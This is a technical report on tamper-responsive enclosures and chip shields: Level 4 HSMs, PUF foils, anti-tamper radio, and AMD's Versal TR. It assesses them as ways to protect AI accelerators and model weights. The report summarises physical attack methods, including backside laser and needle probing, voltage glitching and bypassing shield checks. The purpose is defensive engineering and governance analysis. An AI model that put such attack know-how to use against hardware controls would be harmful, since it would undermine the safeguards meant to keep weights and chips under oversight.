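IBM has the longest record at Level 4. Weingart published the physical-security design for the research system μABYSS in 1987. By October 1999, Weingart and colleagues at IBM had described the validation of the IBM 4758, a card that plugs into a server and performs cryptography inside a tamper-responsive boundary. According to Tech Monitor, the card was the first product to reach Level 4 of the original standard, FIPS 140-1. The validated product therefore came at most 12 years after the published research.

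In 2000, IBM released a second generation of the 4758 in two versions with different physical protection, according to the security policy for a later card (IBM, 2007). One version reached Level 4 and the other Level 3, so not all of IBM's customers wanted the highest level.

Later cards used the same approach. IBM introduced the 4764 in 2003, and the 4765 received its Level 4 certificate in February 2011, according to Cryptsoft. The 4769 followed in November 2021, according to the sec-certs database of security certificates (*IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*). The current model, the 4770, received a Level 4 certificate in August 2023 (NIST, *Certificate #4558*, 2023).

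A product can be on sale before it has a Level 4 certificate, so the certificate's date is a late marker of commercial availability. *PCI-HSM v4.0 certification for CEX8S/4770 on IBM Z16* (Kisley, 2023) reported in April that a version of the 4770 for IBM's z16 mainframe had passed the payment industry's certification. That was four months before NIST validated a version with different firmware.

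### The ENFORCER: a server inside a Level 4 box

Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 appears to be a closer precedent, because its protected box has room for an ordinary server board with up to 16 processor cores and four memory modules of up to 64 gigabytes each. A tamper-sensitive membrane completely covers the inner metal box that holds the board. NIST's *Certificate #3932* records the ENFORCER R1's validation in May 2021.

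The software company HashiCorp's partner page, *Private Machines*, advertises a related model, the ENFORCER SRX1, as the first server with Level 4 certification. Private Machines' security policy for the R1 describes a narrower certification, which covers the enclosure and the small security processor that manages the keys but excludes the server board. Switching the board on permanently invalidates the certificate, erases most of the keys and turns a status light blue.

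The membrane and sensors are still in place after the server starts, so the box may still protect it well, but no laboratory has confirmed this at Level 4. The ENFORCER shows that a company can wrap a server-sized space in a tamper-responsive membrane. It is not an example of a general-purpose server running within the scope of a Level 4 certificate, and none of the approved configurations includes a GPU.

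The enclosure also has few openings. All its connections run through two ribbon cables, and users reach the security processor over a slow serial port. If the sensors detect tampering, Private Machines will not reset the unit. Someone else might get it working again, but it would lack the manufacturer's signed certificates, so users could see that it was no longer in its original state.

### How long validation takes

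A laboratory tests a module before it joins NIST's queue. At the end of November 2026, NIST's *IUT list* of modules in laboratory testing still included several from March 2024, more than two and a half years earlier. Two were security modules that Marvell designed to go inside larger chips. Some of these projects may be inactive, since NIST publishes the list as a marketing service and does not know when each laboratory will finish.

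The time in NIST's queue varies widely:

- The ENFORCER R1 was there for at least 215 days, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.
- An Intel module for network hardware took at least 341 days in 2025 and 2026, and 250 of them passed before its review began, as sec-certs records.
- A DigiCert software module took at least 81 days in 2026, also according to sec-certs.

IBM's 4770 probably took longer than any of these. It received a new certificate under the older FIPS 140-2 in August 2023. Since April 2022, NIST has accepted reports under that standard only if they leave a certificate's expiry date unchanged, which suggests that IBM had applied at least 16 months before it got the certificate.

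Such delays are awkward for accelerators because new generations arrive quickly. Nvidia announced Hopper and Blackwell only two years apart, so a certificate could easily arrive when the next generation is already close. A maker could avoid this by validating a separate security component and reusing it in several generations, or it could sell the accelerator first and add the certificate later. Thales Trusted Cyber Technologies says it released new software for its Luna T-Series HSMs in September 2025 and a validated version in August 2026.

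### The current Level 4 list

Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices in April 2025, all from IBM and Private Machines. That count is now out of date because NIST has replaced FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3. The newer version refers to international standards for its requirements and tests, and NIST describes few major technical changes but several procedural ones. NIST moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list after 21 September 2026, and agencies can no longer choose those modules for new systems.

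The certificates for IBM's 4769 and 4770 expired on that date. The ENFORCER R1's had already expired in May, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*. Expiry doesn't make the devices easier to open, but their makers need new certificates to keep selling them for new federal systems.

On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed two versions of the IBM 4770 under review for FIPS 140-3. An ENFORCER R2 from Private Machines had been waiting for review in September 2025, according to sec-certs, but it was not among the 172 modules displayed. The company may have withdrawn it or already received a certificate, or it may be one of nine modules that NIST doesn't display. The list also omits the security level sought for each module, so another company could be closer to Level 4 than it appears.

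### Why the lack of a public break is weak evidence

Petrie and Aarne note a successful attack on an older IBM coprocessor, but no publicly known break of the current IBM and Private Machines devices. They say it is unclear how well these devices would withstand state-backed attackers.

University researchers usually publish when they break a device, so if they have tried and published nothing, that is evidence that they failed. But an intelligence service has good reason to keep a successful attack secret. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attacker can break a device. If the attacker is a university team that would publish a success 90% of the time, the absence of a public break lowers the chance to about 9%. If it is an intelligence service whose success would become public only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%.

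The lack of published physical attacks on HSMs may be weaker evidence of their security than it seems. The attacks on server memory needed only cheap equipment, whereas someone studying an HSM may have to destroy several expensive units. IBM and Private Machines also publish little about their physical defences. States may be well ahead of public researchers, too. Weingart wrote in 2000 that the US government had worked on physical security for more than 25 years and that its results remained classified.

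HSM makers do not promise to defeat such attackers. In *Tamper Protection*, a manual page for its Luna HSMs, Thales concedes that someone with unlimited resources and a well-equipped laboratory might get through the physical protection. Thales adds that the attacker would still need the owner's password or authentication keys to make sense of the data, and it holds the customer responsible for preventing the device's theft.

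This last condition is hard to transfer to AI accelerators. A bank that buys an HSM wants to keep its own keys safe, so it puts the device in a guarded room and reports suspicious events. An owner who wants to evade an export control or a treaty would have years of private access and many spare units. The commercial record of HSMs is therefore more relevant to a developer guarding its own weights than to a government that wants to restrict somebody else's chips.

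### What carries over to an accelerator

The table compares HSMs with Nvidia's H100 and the DGX H100, a server with eight H100s. The HSM figures come partly from product sheets by Futurex and Securosys (2025). The price and sales figures are rough orders of magnitude.

| | HSM | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 225 watts for a Futurex rack unit | Up to 700 watts for one H100, and about 10 kilowatts for the eight-GPU server |
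| Size | 4 to 9 cm high and 7.5 to 18.4 kg for the two rack units | About 36 cm high and 130 kg for the eight-GPU server |
| Data links | Two ribbon cables on the ENFORCER, or one PCIe connector on an IBM card | PCIe, plus 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink traffic for each H100 |
| Price | Under $1,000 for the smallest USB devices, and tens of thousands of dollars for some rack units | Tens of thousands of dollars for each GPU |
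| Repair | The owner usually replaces the whole unit | Technicians replace failed parts inside the server |
| Units sold | Few public figures, but probably far fewer than accelerators | Millions a year |

The mesh, battery and sensors could in principle protect an accelerator, and IBM's cards show that a PCIe connection can cross a tamper-responsive boundary. But accelerators also need much faster links. Petrie and Aarne describe a current network card that handles 100 gigabytes per second. The enclosure would also have to let out far more heat than an HSM produces.

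An AI accelerator is also harder to erase than an HSM. An HSM protects a few small keys, while an H100 can hold 80 gigabytes of unencrypted data. Its memory can accept about 3.35 terabytes per second, so overwriting everything would take at least 24 milliseconds, 80 times as long as the ENFORCER's slower erasure time. Overwriting would also work only if the chip still had power and functioned normally during the attack. Cutting the power is simpler, but the data would fade gradually, and more slowly in the cold.

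The ENFORCER's method of erasing one key that encrypts everything else would solve this problem, but only if the accelerator encrypted its memory. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting memory traffic on an H100 would take about 11% of the chip's computing power. To protect weights as quickly as an HSM protects keys, a maker therefore has to change the chip as well as build a box around it. Protecting only the attestation key would require much less change to the existing HSM approach, because the key is small enough to erase almost at once.

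## Sealed enclosures for AI servers: heat, cables, repairs and false alarms

Researchers have built prototype enclosures for a small circuit board and for an ordinary server with two CPUs. Neither contained an AI accelerator, and O'Gara and colleagues noted in 2025 that existing anti-tamper techniques still lacked extensive testing on high-performance AI chips. Tamper sensing is fairly well understood, but it is harder to combine with a device that gives off more than a kilowatt of heat, exchanges data with dozens of other devices and sometimes breaks.

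### A foil that produces its own key

The mesh around an HSM needs a battery, which wears out and complicates shipping. In *B-TREPID* (2018), Immler and colleagues proposed a battery-free envelope that uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variations yield a cryptographic key.

The envelope is a foil about 0.3 mm thick, measuring 18.5 by 9 cm, that wraps around a case with the circuit board inside. Two layers of the foil each carry 16 copper tracks, with plastic between them. Wherever an upper track crosses a lower one, the pair acts as a tiny capacitor, and its capacitance differs slightly from one foil to the next. The device uses these differences every time it starts:

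1. A circuit inside the envelope checks the tracks for breaks and short circuits.
2. It compares pairs of capacitors, which gives 128 values.
3. It corrects small errors in the values and computes a key from them.
4. It uses the key to decrypt the device's firmware.

A hole 0.3 mm wide destroys two tracks and changes some of the values. The device then computes the wrong key, so the firmware stays encrypted. The key doesn't exist while the power is off, so no battery is needed to protect it. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes faster detection as an addition for when the device is running, because the key is then in memory and an attacker could try to read it.

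The main difficulty is telling damage from ordinary variation. Capacitance drifts with temperature, so the device has to tolerate some change, but if it tolerates too much, it will also correct the changes caused by drilling. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, studied this in a related design that covers one side of a board. Across 115 covers, the values had a standard deviation of about 2,240 units, and this variation makes each key unique. Warming a cover from 20 to 60 °C moved most of its values by up to 700 units and the worst by 1,500, about two-thirds of that standard deviation.

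Garb and colleagues designed an error-correcting code that corrects ordinary noise but still leaves an attacker who drills through the cover up to 100 bits of the key to guess. They tested the code in a simulation based on measurements of the covers, and described it as a step towards commercial deployment. Their temperature measurements stopped at 60 °C, and they warn that higher temperatures cause larger shifts. An enclosure close to a GPU would probably need testing well above 60 °C.

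Manufacturing looks like a smaller obstacle. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper Resistance* describes a cover made with the same process as ordinary flexible circuit boards, so a maker wouldn't need specialised equipment.

A PUF protects an attestation key well, because that key is unique to one device and useless once lost. It is less suited to stopping a stolen accelerator from working. Petrie and Aarne point out that to do that, the PUF key would have to encrypt something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. But firmware is usually the same on every chip of a given model, so one employee who leaked a copy could help an attacker get all the disabled chips of that model working again.

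### Radio waves inside a server case

An anti-tamper radio uses the server's own metal case, because wrapping a whole server in foil would be awkward. One antenna inside the case transmits a signal, and another records it after it bounces off the boards, cables and walls. Anything that enters the case changes the reflections, and an attacker would find it practically impossible to calculate how to cancel the change.

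In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues measured the radio signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz and compared each reading with a reference from the intact case. A robot simulated attacks by lowering metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside.

A working server is a harder test because its fans turn and its parts expand as they warm up. The researchers used a Dell server about 9 cm high and switched its processors between idle and full load in a cycle of about three hours. They first recorded 300 normal readings and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. Then, for 10 days, the robot repeatedly inserted a needle 1 mm thick to a depth of 40 mm.

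With the alarm threshold set so that no normal reading would trigger it, a professional instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. These results are good for a first prototype, but they cover only the part of the server that the antennas could monitor well. About 50 other holes that the needle could reach were outside that area and would have needed more antennas. The underside of the main circuit board was probably also poorly covered, because radio waves are weak close to a metal wall.

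Detection is also slow. The professional instrument took about 250 milliseconds per reading, and the system averaged ten readings, so a completely new average took 2.5 seconds. With the low-cost chips, it took 7 seconds. The ENFORCER's slower erasure time is 300 microseconds, so detection would account for almost all of the delay. Staat and colleagues expect further engineering to shorten the delay.

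The test didn't include several attacks that a capable opponent would try. For example, a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire would disturb the radio waves much less than a metal one. The robot also used existing holes, whereas a real attacker might have to drill, which would probably make detection easier. The test also didn't cover the temperatures, humidity and shocks of shipping, and the radio equipment was outside the server, where an attacker could have disconnected it.

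The method's one large practical advantage over a mesh or foil is that a technician can open the case, replace a part, close it and record a new reference. But the radio needs a battery, because the owner has to treat any loss of power as a possible break-in. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) combines the method with a panel that can electronically change how it reflects radio waves.

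### TamperSec and Earendil

TamperSec is a start-up that develops secure enclosures for AI hardware. In a notice recruiting two engineers and a head of business development, the company says its product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, which would stop attackers from stealing weights or disabling controls on the chip. The work includes designing sensor layers and building prototypes, which suggests the product is still in development rather than on sale.

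Earendil, another start-up in this field, has no product page that a buyer could easily find. There is no good evidence that a customer can order and receive an enclosure from either company.

Longview Philanthropy is also funding early work. Its *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers a total of $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes and secure enclosures, and for attempts to break them. That could pay for several good prototypes but is probably too little to put an enclosure into mass production.

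Chip makers sometimes leave this protection to their customers. In September 2026, AMD advised high-risk customers to consider tamper-responsive enclosures in response to an optical attack on some of its older programmable chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. An accelerator buyer who followed similar advice today would have to commission an enclosure design.

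### Getting the heat out

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne, and its two dies have a combined area of roughly 16 square centimetres. All of that heat has to cross the barrier. They consider a thin barrier between the chip and its cooler, an opening for the coolant, and a sealed cooling loop.

A barrier between the chip and the cooler has to conduct heat extremely well. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

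ΔT = *Pd* / (*kA*),

where *P* is the heat flowing through it, *d* its thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. The plastic in the PUF envelope, polyimide, has a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. A layer of it 0.3 mm thick would need a temperature difference of more than 1,000 °C to carry a B200's heat. Even one-tenth of that thickness would need more than 100 °C.

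Silicon conducts heat about 600 times better, so the same thickness would add only about 2 °C. The existing foils therefore can't go under a powerful accelerator's cooler, but a silicon layer containing sensors could. AMD is bonding such a layer to the back of its Versal TR. The chip maker would have to build this layer into the package, so it is a poor choice for accelerators that are already installed.

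If the barrier encloses the cooler as well, the coolant can carry heat out through the wall. Removing 1,200 watts with a 10 °C rise in temperature takes about 100 litres of air per second, but only about 0.03 litres of water, so an air-cooled enclosure needs large vents, while a liquid-cooled one needs only two tubes. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air vents with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape. The foam would restrict airflow, so the fans would have to work harder.

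The most closed design circulates liquid entirely inside the enclosure and passes the heat to a second liquid at the wall. It needs no opening for coolant, but the heat exchanger adds a temperature difference. The pump is also inside, where nobody can service it, and so would any leaks be. *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) notes that cooling plates mounted directly on chips can leak, and that existing sensors respond only after a leak has begun. It proposes predicting leaks from sensor data, but its test used seven days of synthetic data, so it doesn't show that a sealed server could run for years without attention.

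Running coolant tubes through the enclosure wall is probably the easiest option for a first product. Large AI systems are moving to liquid cooling anyway, and Nvidia's 72-GPU racks already require it. Cooling limits where the barrier can go and what it can be made of, but it doesn't rule out an enclosure.

### Power and data cables

The PUF envelope has a single cable for communication, but an accelerator needs thick power cables and links that carry a thousand times more data than most HSMs handle. A Blackwell Ultra GPU, used in the B300, exchanges up to 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink, according to Supermicro's *Secure AI*.

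The position of the wall determines how much of this data needs encryption. If the wall surrounds one GPU, all of that GPU's NVLink traffic must be encrypted, but if it surrounds a whole 72-GPU rack, NVLink traffic stays inside and only the ordinary network traffic needs encryption. The network card that Petrie and Aarne describe carries about one-eighteenth as much data as NVLink, and such cards often already have encryption circuits.

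An attacker outside the enclosure can also use the power cables. Changes in power use give clues about what the chip is computing, and disturbing the voltage can cause errors. An enclosure therefore needs filters and voltage sensors where the power comes in, as well as protection for its walls.

The draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues specifies racks with radio shielding, power conditioning, and protected routes for nearby cables. These measures reduce the information that leaks out. But a shielded rack has no sensors to detect someone opening it, so a company that sells one is not necessarily close to selling a tamper-responsive rack.

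Openings for cables and tubes could also interfere with an anti-tamper radio. The 2.5 mm holes in Staat and colleagues' test had a negligible effect, but they were much smaller than the radio wavelengths of 3 to 14 cm. A bundle of cables might need an opening several centimetres wide. Some of the signal could escape through it, and movement outside the server might then affect the reading.

### How much to put inside one enclosure

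A larger enclosure keeps more of the fast links inside, but it has to release more heat and is more likely to contain a broken part. The table assumes 1,200 watts per GPU and ignores heat from other components. It also assumes each GPU has a 5% chance of failing in a year, an illustrative figure, not a measured one.

| Boundary | GPUs inside | Heat from the GPUs | Fast links that cross the wall | Chance of at least one GPU failure in a year |
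|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | 1.2 kW | CPU and NVLink | 5% |
| Board in a GB200 rack | 2 | 2.4 kW | NVLink and network | 10% |
| Tray in a GB200 rack | 4 | 4.8 kW | NVLink and network | 19% |
| Eight-GPU server | 8 | 9.6 kW | Network | 34% |
| 72-GPU rack | 72 | 86 kW | Network | 97.5% |

The eight-GPU server looks like the best starting point for a company that doesn't make chips, because the NVLink connections stay inside the enclosure, about two enclosures in three would get through a year without a GPU failure, and the outer dimensions are fairly standard. The chip package is the better choice for a chip maker, which can redesign the package and doesn't have to let anyone repair it.

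### Repairs behind a seal

The table's failure figures use the same formula as the chance of a stolen key in a fleet and assume that GPUs fail independently. At the 5% rate, a 72-GPU rack would average 3.6 failures a year. Power supplies, pumps and network cards also fail, which gives designers a reason to keep as many of them as possible outside the enclosure.

One response is to replace the whole unit without ever opening the enclosure. This works for a single chip, but replacing a four-GPU tray because one GPU failed would waste three good ones. Another is to install spare GPUs. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain spare memory to replace regions that wear out. Spares are easier to use in Nvidia's racks, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where each accelerator connects to its neighbours and one failure disrupts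 the routes between others.

The number of spares needed depends heavily on the failure rate. Suppose a rack of 72 GPUs has to stay sealed for three years. If 5% of the GPUs fail each year, the owner should expect about 10 failures, and would have to allow for 15, a fifth of the rack, to be about 95% sure of having enough working GPUs at the end. If 1% fail each year, allowing for 5 failures would be enough.

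Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept added costs of 1% to 2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from leaders. The spares would do useful work until others failed, and an owner would have to replace broken GPUs anyway, so the true extra cost is less than a fifth. Even so, a sealed rack looks expensive unless far fewer than 5% of GPUs fail each year. A manufacturer with good failure data could settle this quickly.

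The remaining option is to let authorised technicians open the enclosure. An anti-tamper radio and a box with ordinary numbered seals both allow this. But at the 5% rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would need about 5,000 repairs a year, and each one would give a dishonest technician a chance to tamper with the hardware. If the owner is the suspect, an inspector or a trusted contractor would have to supervise the repairs instead. A forum post, *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, suggests that repairable boxes make more sense in a heavily guarded site, where the box mainly has to slow an intruder down.

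### How many false alarms are acceptable

A false alarm happens when a sensor reacts to something harmless, such as a temperature swing or a knock during maintenance. If each device averages one false alarm per 1,000 years of operation, a fleet of 100,000 devices will average 100 false alarms a year. If every alarm permanently disables a device, the owner loses 100 accelerators a year.

That is only 0.1% of the fleet, far less than the 5% that would fail for other reasons in the earlier example, so the average loss is tolerable. But a training run that used the whole fleet would be interrupted every three to four days. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts could interfere with training even if they are rare on any single chip.

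The calculation assumes that each device's false alarms are independent, but false alarms with a shared cause are more dangerous. A pump failure could overheat a whole row of racks at once, and an earthquake could shake every enclosure in a building. If the response to an alarm is destructive, the owner could lose an entire data centre in one such event. Before a large customer accepted that risk, a maker would need to show that its sensors can distinguish these events from attacks.

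Proving a low rate of false alarms also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 1,000 device-years, a maker would need about 3,000 device-years of testing without a false alarm. It could do this with 3,000 devices in a year or 12,000 in three months. Staat and colleagues' 10-day test amounts to about 0.03 device-years, and they used the same data to choose a threshold that would produce no false alarms in it.

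Requiring two sensors to react together can reduce false responses. If two independent sensors each have one false alarm a year, and the device responds only when both react within the same minute, false responses would occur about once in 260,000 years. But an attacker then has to defeat only one sensor to prevent a response. Petrie and Aarne propose the opposite arrangement, in which any one of many sensors can trigger the response, so an attacker has to defeat all of them. That is more secure, but every added sensor is another source of false alarms.

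### What the device should do after an alarm

The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the device responds. If it only records the alarm and alerts someone, someone has to inspect it. If it erases its keys, the owner also has to set it up again and may need the manufacturer's help to restore its identity. If it permanently disables the chip, the owner loses the accelerator.

Real attacks are likely to be much rarer than false alarms. If a fleet has 100 false alarms and one real attack in a year, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. That is enough to justify inspecting a device, but usually not destroying it. Designers of devices that self-destruct therefore have to make the sensors less sensitive, which makes it easier for a careful attacker to avoid detection. Sensors in tamper-evident devices can react to much smaller changes because a false alarm only leads to an inspection.

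MIRI's study of side channels proposes cheap enclosures fitted with sensors, along with unannounced inspections, for cases where a party wants to stay in an agreement. Its researcher expects the defender to have the advantage in guarded facilities, but based that judgement on three weeks of work.

When the device has to erase its keys to protect secrets, a false alarm is inconvenient but not disastrous if the owner has a copy of the weights elsewhere.

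Engineers have several options when the chip itself has to stop working, as with a smuggled accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe applying an excessive voltage to vulnerable circuits, which might work on existing accelerators. They also describe antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage permanently closes. A chip with thousands of antifuses could stop working if the wrong ones closed, but the manufacturer would have to design them in. O'Gara and colleagues add that a device could delete the calibration values its data connections need.

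Destroying the chip is the most drastic response to tampering. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, argued that this gives stronger protection than erasing secrets. Licensed specialists carried out eight tests, some of which destroyed the chip, while others left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker left safe containment, transport certification and better integration with tamper sensors for future work. A data centre would also need permits and trained staff, so commercial servers are unlikely to use this method.

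A reversible shutdown would avoid much of the loss from a false alarm. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes security blocks that let an accelerator run only while it has a valid licence. Each licence is tied to a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old one. If an enclosure raised an alarm, the authority that issues licences could withhold the next one until an inspector had checked the device. After a false alarm, the owner would lose some working time but keep the accelerator. A stolen chip would stop when its licence ran out, unless the thief could alter thousands of separate blocks. Licences would have to be short because a stolen chip could run until its licence expired, so every honest owner would depend on the authority to renew licences on time.

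## AMD's Versal TR: a catalogue chip with tamper sensors bonded to its back

A chip maker can put tamper sensors inside the chip's own package without much changing how the server is cabled or repaired. On 12 November 2026, AMD announced Versal TR (for "tamper-resistant"), a family of three chips built this way. They are adaptive systems-on-chip, which combine ordinary processors, circuits for AI, and programmable logic that customers can configure. Each has a second die bonded to its back to detect physical attacks. AMD plans to sell them as standard products for defence, finance, industrial infrastructure and data-centre networking, with samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028.

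### Why attackers go in through the back

A die has its transistors and wiring on its front face, which designers of secure chips have traditionally protected with a fine metal mesh. But manufacturers now mount most high-performance chips face down, which allows more and shorter connections. The mesh then faces the circuit board, and the bare silicon back faces up.

Silicon lets near-infrared light through. TechRadar explains that an attacker who removes the package's lid and grinds down the silicon can watch individual transistors switch, or aim a laser at them to cause errors. Neither attack disturbs the mesh on the other side of the chip.

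Attackers can use a needle instead of light. *Si Substrate Backside* (Nagata and Miki, 2024) describes pressing a needle against the back of a chip and recording tiny voltage changes while the chip runs. The changes were about 20 millivolts, and some 10,000 recordings were enough to work out the 128-bit key of an encryption circuit that had no defence against this. In other experiments, pulses of up to 320 volts sent through the needle flipped bits inside the chip, and the researchers recovered a whole key by comparing the faulty results with correct ones. One of their test chips used a manufacturing process from around 2000, with much larger features than a modern GPU, so hitting the right circuit on an H100 would probably be harder.

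Leakback CRC, a paper on optical probing, reconstructed complete circuit designs from AMD's older 7-series programmable chips. AMD responded in February 2026 that the attack was outside those chips' threat model, and gave the same answer to another optical attack in September.

### How the shield works

The protection die covers the entire back of the computing die, and both dies contain working circuits. According to AMD's release in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the protection die's sensors detect physical attacks, and the chip will not start if someone has tampered with that die or removed it. AMD's product page, as TechRadar describes it, says that the sensors form an array across the full die and that a "cryptographic binding" links the two dies.

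Nagata and Miki's design is the closest published one to AMD's, and it shows how such a sensor can work. They thin the working die to 0.02 mm and bond a silicon layer 0.375 mm thick to its back. A single copper line winds back and forth across this layer. A cut anywhere on the line stops the current, whereas in a mesh the current could flow around the damage.

The copper also forms a capacitor, which lets the chip detect a probe before it cuts anything. A circuit charges the capacitor, discharges it at a fixed rate, and counts pulses to time the discharge. A nearby probe changes the capacitance and therefore the count, and a cut line reduces the count to its minimum. Nagata and Miki built the bonded structure, but their sensor results come from a simulation. The copper also blocks infrared light, but only where it covers the circuits. In a related design with copper strips in the back of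 the die itself, a broad infrared beam still had about 35% of its usual effect.

AMD hasn't explained the details that determine how well its cryptographic binding protects the chip. TechRadar infers that each shield works only with its own computing die, so an attacker can't fit a substitute. If the computing die only checks the shield's identity, an attacker who can alter the die might be able to bypass the check. A stronger design would require a secret from the shield to decrypt the computing die's keys. Removing the shield would then make the keys unusable, much as drilling through a PUF envelope does.

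Versal TR also has better protection against voltage glitches, brief disturbances that can make a chip accept unsigned firmware. AMD improved its existing detector and added a second of a different kind, and together they can detect glitches on two supply lines at once. AMD has good reason to work on this, because in 2021 researchers at TU Berlin used voltage glitches to extract keys from the security processor in its EPYC server CPUs, according to TechRadar.

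A new "memory element aging sensor" helps protect keys. Memory that stores the same value for years can wear in a pattern that reveals the value, and the sensor's name suggests that it detects such wear. At start-up, the chips can also check firmware with more than one signature scheme, including two designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. If a customer requires firmware to pass two schemes, a flaw in one won't be enough for an attacker to load false firmware.

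### What AMD does not promise

AMD states in a footnote to its announcement that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof and that the protection covers only specified methods of attack. According to TechRadar, AMD lists those methods in product documentation that its public page doesn't link to. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the list includes, for example, grinding away part of the shield in a laboratory and repairing the sensor lines with a focused ion beam.

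Independent testing can't begin before samples arrive in the second half of 2027, and it may start later if university laboratories have to wait to buy production chips in 2028. Until testing begins, the only evidence for the shield's strength is AMD's description of it.

The release also doesn't mention erasing keys or stopping a chip that is already running. Refusing to start is a tamper response because it disables the device, but it takes effect only at the next start. That is enough if an attacker has to switch the chip off to remove the shield, because that clears its working memory, but not if the attacker can get through the shield while the chip is computing. A permanent key in the silicon could also survive in a chip that refuses to start, and a laboratory might try to read it with a microscope. Versal TR is therefore between a tamper-resistant chip and a fully tamper-responsive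 one, and AMD's customer documentation may show which it is closer to.

### From CEA-Leti's prototype to a catalogue part

The idea of shielding a chip's back dates to at least 2017, when the French research institute CEA-Leti described its version in *Shielding chip backsides from physical attacks*. A winding metal line runs between two layers of polymer, one of which blocks infrared light. Vertical connections through the silicon let the chip check the line for damage. A patterned metal screen scatters lasers, and deep cavities at random positions make the die break if someone tries to thin it. CEA-Leti attacked prototypes with chemicals, ion beams and infrared lasers, and judged the shield effective.

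Its next task was to balance protection and cost. The design paper, *A Novel Structure for Backside Protection Against Physical Attacks on Secure Chips*, says standard packaging techniques are enough to make the shield, so cost was probably a bigger obstacle than manufacturing know-how. In 2024, researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute still described shields that detect attacks on the back as highly effective but expensive and highly customised, according to TechRadar.

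AMD spreads the design cost over many customers. Sugue (2026) reports in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* that those who need this protection today often build it themselves from enclosures and special-purpose chips. Each Versal TR chip has the same footprint as an unprotected version already on sale, so a customer can design a product around the ordinary chip and switch to the protected one later with little extra work.

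| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | CEA-Leti reports attacks on its prototype shields |
| April 2024 | AMD unveils the base family, Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 |
| Late 2025 | AMD ships the first production chips of a sister family, Versal Prime Series Gen 2 |
| November 2026 | AMD announces Versal TR |
| Second half of 2027 | AMD expects to supply samples |
| First half of 2028 | AMD expects to begin production |

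The dates for the base and sister families come from TechPowerUp (2024) and AMD. If AMD keeps to its schedule, Versal TR will reach production 14 to 20 months after its announcement. The sister family took about as long, so the schedule looks realistic, although the new method of bonding sensors to the die could cause delays that an ordinary chip wouldn't have.

The protected version will still arrive nearly four years after AMD unveiled the base family. Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, so a data-centre GPU with a similar delay would be replaced before its shield arrived. To avoid this, a GPU maker would have to develop the shield alongside the chip.

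### Is it an AI accelerator?

Versal TR can run AI models, but AMD designed the base family for machines that process data from their own sensors, such as cars and industrial equipment. AMD divides this work into preparing the sensor data, running an AI model on it, and deciding what to do. The table compares the largest chip in the family with Nvidia's H100. The Versal figures for speed without shortcuts, transistors and memory are estimates from *AMD Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 for Vision and Automotive* (Knopp and Chu, 2024) for the unprotected counterpart.

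| | Largest Versal AI Edge Gen 2 chip | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, without shortcuts | 184 trillion | About 2,000 trillion |
| Transistors | 36 billion | 80 billion |
| Memory bandwidth | Up to 170 gigabytes per second | About 3,350 gigabytes per second |
| Main memory | Outside the package | Inside the package |

AMD's release gives a figure of 369 trillion operations per second. That is almost exactly double Knopp and Chu's number, so it probably includes the speedup from skipping zeros in the calculation.

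Memory is the larger limitation for language models. A chip normally has to read all of a model's weights to produce one token for one user. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, this would take the Versal chip at least 0.4 seconds, even if enough memory were attached, compared with about 0.02 seconds for an H100. Versal TR is not a practical choice for training or serving a leading model.

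Its memory is also outside the shield, so protecting a model's weights would require encrypting the traffic between them.

Versal TR could become the first chip on sale that both runs AI models and has tamper sensors across its back. Anyone forecasting "the first tamper-responsive AI accelerator" therefore has to say whether a chip of this size counts, because the answer could change the predicted date by years.

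### What a data-centre GPU would need

AMD has not announced a GPU with this protection. What follows is inference from the published designs and from the dimensions of existing GPUs.

Heat leaves a GPU through its back, so the shield would be between the transistors and the cooler. A silicon layer like Nagata and Miki's would conduct the heat well enough, but the polymer in CEA-Leti's shield probably would not. The sensors in a silicon shield would also have to stay accurate through the quick changes in temperature and voltage inside the package as the GPU switches between idle and full load.

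Size is a harder problem. An H100's die covers about 8 square centimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and a B200 has two large dies. A maker could give each die its own shield, but the connections between the dies would need separate protection.

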